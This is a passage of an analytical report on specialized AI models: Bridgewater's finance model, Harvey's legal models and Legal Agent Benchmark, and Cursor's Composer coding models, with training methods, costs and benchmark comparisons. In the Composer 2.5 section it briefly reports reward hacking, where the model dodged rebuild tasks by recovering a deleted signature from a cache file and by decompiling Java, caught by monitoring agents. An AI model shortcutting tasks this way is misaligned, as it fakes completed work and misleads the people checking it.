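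That was still below all five frontier models with expert prompts, so the private labels had so far produced a cheaper model but not a better one. Three changes to the training then raised its score to 84.7 percent.

The largest gain came from the order of the examples. A model trained on batches that each contained one task, rotating through all six, was 12.1 percent more accurate than a model trained on batches that mixed them. The difference suggests that even closely related tasks can interfere with each other during training.

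The second change concerned how much a single token can affect the model. The answers come from a slightly older copy of the model than the one in training, so the method weights each token by

*r* = *p*(now) / *p*(when written).

A token whose probability has risen from 2 to 10 percent has an *r* of 5 and can dominate the update. A method called CISPO limits the weight but keeps the token, so that each one contributes

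*w* × *A* × log *p*(now),

where *A* is the answer's score relative to its group and *w* is *r* held between a floor and a ceiling. Su and colleagues set the floor and ceiling at unequal distances from 1. They report a gain of 10.1 percent over the standard weighting.

Finally, the team added a version of on-policy distillation that used the model's own best earlier version as the teacher. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher, but only if it had just achieved the best score so far on a separate set of validation documents. This improved performance by 3.1 percent compared with keeping the original Qwen model as the teacher.

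These gains add up to much more than the 11.2 points between 73.5 and 84.7 percent because the ablation table starts from the full recipe and removes one part at a time. Each row shows how much the full recipe depends on a part, not what that part would add on its own.

### Fewer errors at a lower price

GPT-5.5 with the expert prompt was wrong on 21.8 percent of documents, while Bridgewater's model was wrong on 15.3 percent, a 29.8 percent reduction in errors. That is a useful improvement, but Bridgewater's model still gets about one document in seven wrong.

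It also cost 13.8 times less per task to run, a saving of about 93 percent before the cost of labeling and training. The low price comes from the base model, which was just as cheap to run before the training. The training made it accurate enough to use.

It is harder to say how far the result holds beyond Bridgewater. Bridgewater chose the tasks, supplied the correct answers and ran the tests. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service on which the team trained the model, and its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists financial judgment among the fields in which customers have beaten frontier models. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* also points out that both companies have an interest in the result, but still considers the result worth noting.

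The study also compared a model trained on these tasks with models given only instructions for them. It therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-235B is a better starting point than GPT-5.5, which might have scored higher still with the same training. A more even comparison would include, in each request to the frontier model, some similar documents and the investors' decisions on them. *Small but mighty* (2026), a commentary on the study by the law firm CMS, describes retrieving examples this way as an alternative to fine-tuning, but more of an add-on that is effective at smaller scales.

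The tasks are also only the first step of an investor's work. Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *Hedge-Bench*, a test made from 102 tasks that hedge fund analysts had done on the job, with the analysts' recorded reasoning as the grading standard. They consider open-ended questions like these the more valuable part of the job. A model that can find where the boilerplate starts in an email may be no help with such questions.

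### Public text and private judgment

Bloomberg added financial text to its model, most of it from the web and much of the rest from news and public filings. Developers of general models can collect or buy the same kind of text, and they train each new generation on more of it. Bridgewater instead added decisions that its investors had never written down. Bridgewater's version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* attributes the model's success to "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text".

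Bloomberg also paid for general training that Bridgewater got free with Qwen. Bloomberg wanted one model for all of finance, while Bridgewater needed one for a few decisions it could define and score. The labels are a convincing explanation of the result, but no experiment has separated their effect from that of these other differences.

The study's own figures also suggest that more of the judgment could be put into words than Su and colleagues imply. Expert instructions raised GPT-5.5's score from 48.5 to 78.2 percent, and Bridgewater's trained model scored 6.5 points higher still. Written instructions therefore accounted for about four fifths of the 36-point gap between a plain prompt and the trained model. The last fifth mattered to Bridgewater because it took the score past the 80 percent threshold.

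Some of that remaining judgment is probably common to experienced investors, and an AI company could hire a few of them to teach it to a model. The rest depends on what Bridgewater in particular wants to read. Even a more capable model can't work that out from general knowledge and would need instructions or examples from the firm. The Decoder adds that a company that hands such data to a frontier developer risks competing later with a product built on it. A company can keep both the data and the resulting weights by training an open-weight model instead.

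### How long the lead may last

In a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor (2026) ask how long Bridgewater's advantage will last. They note that earlier specialized models said to match frontier models had often matched only the previous generation. The legal AI company Harvey, for instance, lost its lead to a Claude model released days before Harvey published its results. They think Bridgewater's advantage may last longer because outside models don't have access to the knowledge behind it, but they note that the large AI companies are hiring specialists to add this kind of expertise to their training data.

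The frontier models' scores allow a rough and very uncertain guess at when they might match Bridgewater's model. OpenAI's models gained 2.4 points in the seven weeks between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and at that rate would catch up by early September 2026. Anthropic's gained 0.8 points in sixteen weeks, and at that rate would take about two and a half years. Su and colleagues emphasize the slow progress, pointing out that GPT-5.4 cost 43 percent more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate.

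OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but neither Bridgewater nor Thinking Machines Lab appears to have published a new comparison on the six tasks. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a July follow-up from the same Bridgewater lab, addresses a different worry, that a specialist may have memorized its training examples. It derives a guaranteed minimum accuracy on new data for a 4-billion-parameter model. This minimum was within 6 to 11 percent of training accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee holds only if the new data resembles the training data.

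Financial news doesn't always meet that condition. An article about Greenland could become relevant the day the claim comes with a tariff, and a model trained on last year's decisions might still discard it. As with Wang's caregiver system, correcting a fine-tuned model requires another round of training, and here it would also require new labels.

Retraining is at least much easier for Bridgewater than it was for Bloomberg, because Bridgewater can use the same labeled documents to train a better open-weight model if one comes out. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Small, a general model with 594 billion parameters. According to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi's *Former OpenAI CTO Launches New Model, Lets Users Train Their Own AI* (2026), it needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning on an investment analysis task to match its predecessor's score after 200, and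 it finished with a higher score. The company also had the new model fine-tune a small one by itself, from preparing the data to fixing errors, which took a little over four hours and cost $426. Both results come from the company itself, and neither uses Bridgewater's tasks.

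## Legal work: how Harvey dropped its own model and later built another

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments. Bridgewater could train a model on its own investors' decisions, but Harvey can't train one on its customers' files, because they are confidential and often legally privileged. Harvey still had a custom model for American case law in 2024, then moved to several general models in 2025 and announced a new legal model, Harvey Tenet, in August 2026. By the following month it had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and over 3,000 customers (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*).

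### The case-law model of 2024

Winston Weinberg, a lawyer, and Gabe Pereyra, an AI researcher, founded Harvey in 2022. They wanted a lawyer to be able to paste in a client's question and get a thorough answer that cited its sources. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, the company first tried two cheaper methods: fine-tuning a general model through a public service, and retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Weinberg said retrieval worked for simple questions, but that researching case law means "finding ammo for your argument", which is much harder.

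Harvey then worked with OpenAI on a custom model. They added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to all American case law. Lawyers from ten of the largest firms compared the model's answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's answers 97 percent of the time, usually because those answers were longer and covered more of the relevant cases. OpenAI gives no figures for GPT-4 with retrieval, which would have been a stronger baseline.

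In May 2024, LawSites' *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024) described plans to sell case-law models in bundles and add more jurisdictions. The same year, Harvey published results on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. The benchmark measures how much of a finished, lawyer-quality document a model produces. Harvey reported 74 percent for its own models. The leading general models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored about 60 percent, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

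### General models overtake it

That lead lasted less than a year. In May 2025 Harvey (2025) announced that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, outperformed the system it had originally tested. All seven ran inside Harvey's software, which the company had adapted to them, so the software may account for part of the improvement. But by February 2026, the general models GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 were beating the original system's score without that software, at about 90 percent.

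Harvey added Anthropic's and Google's models to OpenAI's and had its software choose among them by default. Harvey found that the models were good at different things. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, drafted well but did badly at preparing for trials, because it had trouble with rules of evidence such as hearsay. Grupen (2026), in *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, adds that using several suppliers makes the service more resilient.

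The analyst firm Sacra writes in *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* that the new models forced Harvey to "scrap" its fine-tuned legal model. Harvey's announcement doesn't mention the case-law model, but a Harvey help page from late 2025 lists only general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the company seems to have dropped its own model without announcing it.

In the 2026 talk *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Pereyra said that post-training hadn't been worthwhile in the past because the next general model soon offered the same improvements. Two years earlier, while promoting the case-law model, Pereyra had advised other founders to pick problems that better models wouldn't solve "as a side effect".

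### The Legal Agent Benchmark

BigLaw Bench mostly tested short answers. In May 2026 Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, with 1,250 longer tasks from 24 areas of law. Harvey modeled each task on work that a partner gives a junior lawyer (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). The agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of documents, only some of them relevant, and has to produce a finished document such as a memo.

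In one task, the client is buying a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the contracts that would change or could end when the company is sold. A language model then grades the agent's memo against 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. One criterion is whether the memo states that a particular license would stop being exclusive after the sale.

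LAB has two scores. The mean score is the average share of criteria a model meets. The all-pass score is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion. Harvey treats all-pass as the main score because when a report identifies eight of ten risks, either of the two it misses could change the price of the deal.

Small changes in the mean can produce large changes in all-pass. If a task has 60 criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability *q*, it passes the task with probability *q*⁶⁰. That is 16 percent when *q* is 97 percent and 30 percent when *q* is 98 percent. In practice a model's misses aren't independent. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean of 91 percent, which would give an all-pass of less than 0.5 percent under the formula. Its actual all-pass was 14 percent, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

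*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported Harvey's first results later that month. Opus 4.7 passed the most tasks, 7.1 percent, at about $50.90 a task, and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1 percent. Agents that checked and then revised a draft scored 1.5 points higher on average than others, while agents that never went back to their draft scored 1.2 points lower.

### A cheap worker with an expensive adviser

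In June, Fireworks, which hosts and trains open-weight models for customers, published tests on 100 LAB tasks. The last column of the table shows the total cost divided by the number of tasks passed.

| Set-up | Mean score | Tasks passed | Total cost | Cost per task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1% | 14 | $954 | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.2% | 11 | $560 | $51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 89.2% | 12 | $121 | $10 |
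| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | – | 18 | $368 | $20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3% | 11 | $75 | $7 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 87.6% | 15 | $84 | $6 |

GLM and Kimi are large open-weight generalists from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI. In the adviser set-up, GLM reads the documents and writes the memo, and it can call Opus as a tool when it is uncertain. It called Opus an average of 0.83 times per task, mostly while checking its draft. Opus only comments and GLM makes the changes, so most of the tokens still come from the cheaper model. In a cascade, Opus would redo the whole task if GLM's answer looked weak. The advice and GLM's extra work added about $3 per call.

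To fine-tune Kimi, Fireworks ran it on LAB tasks, kept the attempts that met the grading criteria and trained it on those. This method doesn't need a stronger model to teach Kimi, because Kimi learns from its own successful attempts. Fireworks also tried reinforcement learning on a different sample of tasks, which raised the mean score to 88.6 percent. Most of the improvement over the original Kimi appeared in a single training step near the end, and Fireworks reports no all-pass result for that model.

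These costs leave out the lawyer's time. When a model passes 15 tasks in 100, somebody has to check all 100 memos to find the complete ones. If each check takes two hours at $300 an hour, checking costs $60,000, while choosing the fine-tuned Kimi over Opus saves $870. A model whose memos each took two minutes less to check would save $1,000.

### Why four tasks in 100 prove little

GLM with its adviser passed four more tasks than Opus alone, and Kimi also passed four more after fine-tuning. If each result were an independent sample of 100 tasks, the difference between 14 and 18 would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +14 points.

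Running both set-ups on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still weak evidence that GLM with its adviser is better than Opus. Only the tasks that one set-up passed and the other failed count as evidence. In the case most favorable to GLM with its adviser, it passed every task Opus passed, plus four more. Two equally good set-ups would still produce a four-to-nothing split, in either direction, one time in eight. The adviser's gain over GLM alone was six tasks. A six-to-nothing split would happen by chance about one time in 32, but Fireworks doesn't report which tasks each set-up passed.

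The way a company runs LAB can change a model's result by more than four tasks. Opus 4.7 passed 14 percent of tasks at $9.54 a task when Fireworks ran it, and 7.1 percent at $50.90 a task when Harvey did, though the two companies used different tasks and graders. In a Fireworks follow-up on 100 legal tasks, the original Kimi K2.6 passed 8 instead of the earlier 11.

The follow-up gave each worker one review from Opus 4.8. Kimi passed one more legal task than before, which Fireworks treats as no change, and GLM-5.2 passed 16 instead of 12. Scores on two programming benchmarks also rose by 4 to 8 points. All six comparisons showed gains, which is more convincing than any single gain. GLM-5.2 gained nothing on the legal tasks from reviewing its own work, which suggests that the stronger model's judgment helped in a way that a second look by the same model couldn't. Fireworks sells the service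 that ran all these open-weight models, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor pointed out that whatever lead there was didn't last. The new Claude model they meant was presumably Opus 4.8, but other evidence on that model is mixed. Fireworks found that Opus 4.8 scored lower than 4.7 on its legal tasks. When Artificial Analysis launched its own version of LAB, Opus 4.8 passed 7.5 percent of tasks, the same as GLM-5.2. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2 percent, almost twice as many.

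The fine-tuned Kimi kept its cost advantage longer than its lead. It cost an eleventh as much as Opus 4.7, but the saving came from choosing Kimi rather than from fine-tuning it, since the original model was slightly cheaper still. As at Bridgewater, training made a cheap general model more useful.

### Harvey Tenet

Harvey then trained a model on a much larger scale, working with Fireworks to make Tenet from Kimi K3, the open-weight general model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Pereyra says Harvey returned to post-training because open-weight models had become good enough for a company focused on one field to reach the frontier in it.

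Harvey needed training tasks that contained no client data. Julio Pereyra, a lawyer at Harvey and Gabe's younger brother, found a way to create them by working backwards. He first decides which legal problems the documents should contain and what a good memo would have to say about them. A model then generates contracts and emails around those problems, and outside experts help make the documents realistic. Because the problems are planted, the grader can check the agent's work against them.

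Tenet's training used about 1,750 of these task environments. The model attempted each task eight times, and Kimi K2.6 graded every attempt. The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues resolved and a bonus for a perfect score, with a slight preference for shorter documents. As in Bridgewater's training, the method compared each attempt with the others on the same task. But where Bridgewater limited the weight of each token separately, Harvey gave every token in an attempt the same weight,

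(*P*(now) / *P*(when written))¹ᐟⁿ,

where *P* is the probability of the whole attempt and *n* its length in tokens. If one token in an answer of 1,000 becomes five times as likely and the rest don't change, the weight rises by only 0.16 percent. A single odd token therefore can't dominate the update, which matters when attempts run to 100,000 tokens.

Training Tenet took about 150 Nvidia B300 chips two months, or roughly 216,000 GPU hours. BloombergGPT took about three times as many hours, on much older chips. At an assumed $5 per GPU hour, training would have cost $1.1 million, not counting the experts or the staff. If Tenet saved $5 a task compared with a closed model, Harvey would need 216,000 tasks to recover that, or 72 for each of its 3,000 customers. A single law firm would find the expense much harder to justify.

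| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, held-out tasks passed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| Cost per LAB task | $5.62 | $5.92 |

The figures come from Fireworks. The near doubling on LAB is stronger evidence than the June results, since it amounts to about 11 more tasks out of 120. But Harvey ran Tenet itself and took Kimi K3's score from the evaluator Vals AI, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. On LAB Contracts, Tenet scored highest of the models tested, but it led Kimi K3 by one task out of 50.

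LAB also resembles Tenet's training tasks, so the other two tests, which were not part of the training, better show whether the model learned something general about legal work. On APEX Agents, a test of long professional tasks, Harvey's software accounts for more than half of the gain. The original Kimi K3 scored 67.5 percent in Harvey's harness, and training added the remaining 6.5 points. On Redline Bench, where Harvey used the test's standard harness, training added 6.2 points. Scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed. Training improved how the model works through a set of documents, but its knowledge of the law still comes from Kimi K3.

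Tenet is therefore a specialist model, but it is as large as the generalist it came from and costs about the same to run. Its Chinese origin may also put off some cautious clients, even though an American host can run the open weights without sending anything to Moonshot. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* points out that Harvey, a company backed by OpenAI, is using Chinese weights for privileged client work.

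### Models for narrower legal jobs

Harvey also trained models for single jobs, which Tenet can call as tools, and these saved much more money. Harvey's Review Table product extracts the same information from up to 10,000 documents and puts each answer, with a citation, in a cell. Harvey worked with the company Applied Compute to train GLM-5.2 inside that product. The trained model's answers scored 3.6 points higher than those of the strongest other models, its citations scored 12.1 points higher, and each cell cost about a tenth as much. The model also learned to leave a cell empty when a question didn't apply to the document.

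This job fits the economic argument for specialized models well. Asking ten questions about each of 10,000 documents takes 100,000 similar calls, all in the same format. They would cost $1,000 at one cent per call, or $100 at a tenth of a cent. Harvey doesn't publish the actual prices.

Harvey and the company Engram trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to search a firm's past work. An ordinary model starts every search without information about the firm and rereads the same files each time. This one processed about 100 million tokens of invented client files in advance, wrote a million tokens of notes and absorbed some of the material into its parameters. It then used 58 percent fewer tokens per completed search, performed about as well as frontier models and cut the cost per query by 90 percent.

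The firm has to pay for the studying before it saves anything, and again as its files change. Law firms also often have to keep one client's documents away from lawyers who act for another, and restricting access to a file is much easier than restricting access to part of what a model has learned.

The third job was examining a company before a merger, where a single task can involve 80 million tokens of documents. No existing combination of model and harness met more than 43.8 percent of the criteria. Harvey wrote a harness in which a lead model searches the documents with code and hands parts of them to other agents. Before training, GLM-5.2 met 46.1 percent of the criteria in this harness and tended to delegate too little of the reading. It met 60.1 percent after training on its own best attempts.

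Harvey has also tried a small model. Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* describes 40 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B, which raised the share of LAB criteria it met from 42.5 to 63 percent. The model learned to read whole documents, as the frontier models did, instead of searching for keywords. The improvement is large, but a model that misses more than a third of the criteria will almost never produce a complete memo.

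### The leaderboards in November 2026

Newer general models have raised the top scores. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) lists scores for 44 models, as of November 19, on a revised version of LAB's 120 held-out tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads, passing 27.1 percent of tasks, followed by two models from Meta's Muse family with 25 percent each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3 percent, Kimi K3 12.9 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 9.2 percent.

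Tenet isn't on the list, and scores from the older version aren't comparable. If Tenet kept its advantage over Kimi K3, it would score between 22 and 24 percent and rank fifth or sixth. Moonshot's newer general model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 11.7 percent, slightly below Kimi K3, so it lacks the improvement that Harvey's training produced. Several models from other companies probably have that improvement, or have reached the same scores some other way. LAB's public tasks may have helped them. Pereyra says that AI developers increasingly report results on LAB, and that Harvey shares data with them to improve their models.

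General models now compete on cost as well. Muse Ember passed 25 percent of the tasks at $0.12 a task, about a fiftieth of what Tenet cost in August. That is just over one cent per million tokens, so low that the price may not last. But Inkling 2 Small, the general model from Thinking Machines Lab, also cost far less than Tenet, passing 21.7 percent at $1.23 a task.

The ranking of models depends heavily on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for a document that contains a serious invented fact, even if it meets every criterion. Under that rule, GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, passing 15 percent of tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96 percent of the criteria, more than any other model near the top, but it averaged 1.68 serious invented facts per task and passed only 8.9 percent of tasks.

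Astra for Law came first with 20.8 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the original version as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work, and the tested version also has its own legal search index. OpenAI appears to have specialized the harness rather than the model. The tested version costs $7.33 a task, about a dollar more than plain GPT-6.2 Astra.

Harvey can build on Astra for Law, and it still uses general models alongside Tenet, which it calls a research preview. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes Harvey using that model to draft documents. Pereyra warns that a model can do very well on Harvey's benchmarks but badly on ordinary assistant tasks, such as writing an email. Harvey therefore runs the same tests with lawyers and customers on its own models as on other companies'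 models.

In the longer term, Pereyra wants to help each firm train a model on how that firm works. Firms used to ask for proof that this would help before they shared any client data, but Harvey needed the data to produce that proof. The invented files have let Harvey show results without client data, and Pereyra says many firms now want to try the method on their own.

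## Coding: Cursor's Composer models

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents, and its maker, the San Francisco company Anysphere, can record how developers and agents work in it. This gave Anysphere real data to train on, whereas Harvey had to invent client files because it couldn't train on real ones. Anysphere at first sold access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then released its own model, Composer, in late 2025. By May 2026, Composer 2.5 had come within four points of the best general models on a third-party test of coding agents, at about a tenth of the price or less. Two months later, Cursor and SpaceX released a larger model that they deliberately made more general.

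### Why a reseller trained its own model

Cursor charged most customers a monthly fee but paid its suppliers for every token. VentureBeat lists a Pro plan at $20 a month. On a benchmark of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort cost $4.10 a task, so the fee would cover about five tasks. The faster version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 a task, so the fee would cover 45. Everyday requests are often smaller than benchmark tasks, and each plan limits usage, but the fee clearly covers more work with Composer 2.5. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts the company's gross margin at around −20 percent, which means Cursor spent about $1.20 to provide the service for each dollar it took in. A large part of that presumably went to model suppliers.

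Cursor's model suppliers were also becoming its competitors. OpenAI sells a coding tool called Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, and both can offer their own models without paying a reseller's margin.

Delay mattered too, since a developer often waits while an agent edits files. A company with its own model can train it to finish easy requests quickly.

Cursor can also train on data from its users. Cursor's *Composer* describes giving users a new version of the model, treating their reactions as a reward signal and shipping an improved version several times a day. OpenAI and Anthropic can collect similar records from their own tools, so this is mainly an advantage over developers without a popular coding product.

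### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model was made. The team considered three open-weight general models as the base, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It tested how well they knew programming libraries, reconstructed a file after many edits, and predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi did best on the first test and DeepSeek on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi, which has 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active), because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The team ignored the models' scores as coding agents because later training can change those drastically.

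The first stage was continued pretraining on text that was mostly code. To check whether this helped, Cursor trained versions of a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of this pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also got higher rewards in reinforcement learning. Cursor also trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model can check these predictions together, which speeds up its answers.

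### Practice in the customers' harness

Cursor used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks. The model worked on virtual computers, with the tools its customers' agents use and a copy of the product's server software. Cursor rewarded code that was correct, concise and well made, and added penalties for bad habits, such as leaving to-do list items unfinished. When a task no longer fit in the model's context, the model summarized its work and continued from the summary. The final reward also applied to the summaries, so the model learned to keep the details it would need.

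Cursor also subtracted a penalty for effort. Apart from a change of symbols, it was

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)ˢ − 1) / (*ks*),

where *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and *k* and *s* set the shape of the curve. Suppose *k* is 1 and *s* is ½. An extra unit of effort then costs 1 at the start of a task but only 0.1 after 99 units. The model has a strong reason to be quick with a simple request and little reason to give up on a long one.

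The technical report's scores show how much the harness matters. All of them come from Cursor's harness except those in the first row and Opus's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figures | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
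| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark of software bugs to fix, Composer 2 beat Kimi by 8.6 points in Cursor's harness but by only 0.7 points when compared with the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Most of the gain on that test could therefore come from a better fit with Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Composer 2 led by at least 10.9 points in both comparisons, so the training did more than fit the model to Cursor's tools.

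The largest gain by far was 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor has good reasons to use its own test. CursorBench tasks require changing a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and their descriptions are shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be. Public tests can also leak into training data. But a company that writes the benchmark, designs the harness and trains the model for the same kind of work will probably do better on that benchmark than on others.

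### The missing name

Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. A user then intercepted a request and found "kimi-k2p5" in the model's identifier, VentureBeat reported, and Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi under an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks, the hosting company that later trained Tenet with Harvey.

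Cursor's Lee Robinson defended the model as largely the company's own work, writing in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that only about a quarter of the computation behind it had gone into the base model.

### Composer 2.5

In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, again built on Kimi K2.5. This time Cursor said its own training made up 85 percent of the total computation. If both figures are right, Cursor's added training grew from about three times the computation used to train the base model to almost six times. That is unusual, because post-training usually takes far less computation than the general training before it. The 85 percent doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from Cursor's training, though, and Cursor would have needed much more computation if it had started without Kimi.

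Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes, the first of which dealt with small mistakes in long tasks. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint as it did with it. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint.

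The second change was to use 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model sometimes found ways to avoid the work. Once it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents.

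### Scores and prices

On the harder CursorBench 3.1, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 64.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 64.8 at their highest effort settings. At their default settings, GPT-5.5 scored 59.2 and Opus 4.7 scored 61.6. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer cost less than $1 per task on this test, while its competitors cost up to $11. Both the scores and the costs come from Cursor.

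The main outside evidence is the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, which averaged scores from three tests, covering bug fixing, command-line work and questions about existing code. Its article *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) reported an initial score of 62 points for Composer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, gives slightly later scores.

| Agent | Index score | Cost per task |
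|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, standard | 63 | $0.07 |
| Composer 2.5, fast | 63 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort, in Codex | 65 | $4.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort, in Claude Code | 67 | $4.10 |

The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The default is the fast version, which costs six times as much, so a customer who keeps it saves a factor of about ten rather than sixty. General models at medium effort are a closer comparison, at $1.24 to $2.21 a task. They scored lower than Composer, but two were slightly faster. Opus 4.7 at medium effort took 5.8 minutes a task in Claude Code, while Composer's fast version took 6.7 minutes.

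These costs are also list prices. Cursor set Composer's price itself, and because it was losing money on each dollar of sales, it may have been charging less than the model cost to serve.

Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 less broadly than the index suggests, gaining 35 points on the bug-fixing test but only 2 and 3 points on the other two. Artificial Analysis dropped the bug-fixing test from the index in June and, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, has since replaced or regraded the other two, so Composer's 63 can't be compared with scores from late 2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the public tests that Cursor reports, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 percent by OpenAI's own count. Whether Composer 2.5 was "frontier-level" therefore depended a good deal on the test.

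### The browser test

In a test by Cursor, which sells Composer, building a web browser from scratch cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, but $1,339 with Composer and Claude Opus 4.8 together. The figures appear in a July 2026 post by the Chinese business commentator Jinduan. The post discusses a July 24 Wall Street Journal report on companies cutting their AI bills, and the figures seem to come from that report.

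The post gives no measure of how well either browser worked. Even if they were equally good, the test compares one expensive generalist with a combination of a specialist and another expensive generalist, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from Composer's training in code. A cheap general model paired with Opus might have saved nearly as much, as GLM did on Harvey's legal tasks. The result is better evidence for dividing up the work than for specialization. Jinduan also concludes that the hardest tasks still need the strongest models to plan and check them.

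### SpaceX and the move to Grok

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. Cursor said that every increase in computation had given it a better model and that it was now "bottlenecked by compute". The deal gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and in June SpaceX agreed to buy it and pay in stock, as Fortune (2026) reported.

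With Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computation. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, it is about 67 times the computation in Kimi K2.5. The companies' joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on July 8 (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It is presumably the one Cursor announced, although the launch post gives no figure for its computation.

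Grok 4.5 is a more general model than Composer 2.5, which Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes as a coding specialist. According to the post, the team kept Grok 4.5's training data "deliberately broader", adding research papers, science problems and office work to trillions of tokens of data from Cursor. Cursor also admits that some of its own code accidentally got into the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, and it left the model's score on that benchmark out of the announcement.

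SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14. The same month, OpenAI said it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12. It later extended the deadline without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The risk of losing a supplier is another reason for a reseller to have its own model. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, and IDC (2026) suggests that access to SpaceX's computers gave Anthropic a reason to do so.

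On November 30 SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build but kept Cursor's agent harness (Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). *Cursor Renamed Grok Build* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that the business added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the purchase and the end of September.

### Does a coding specialist need scale?

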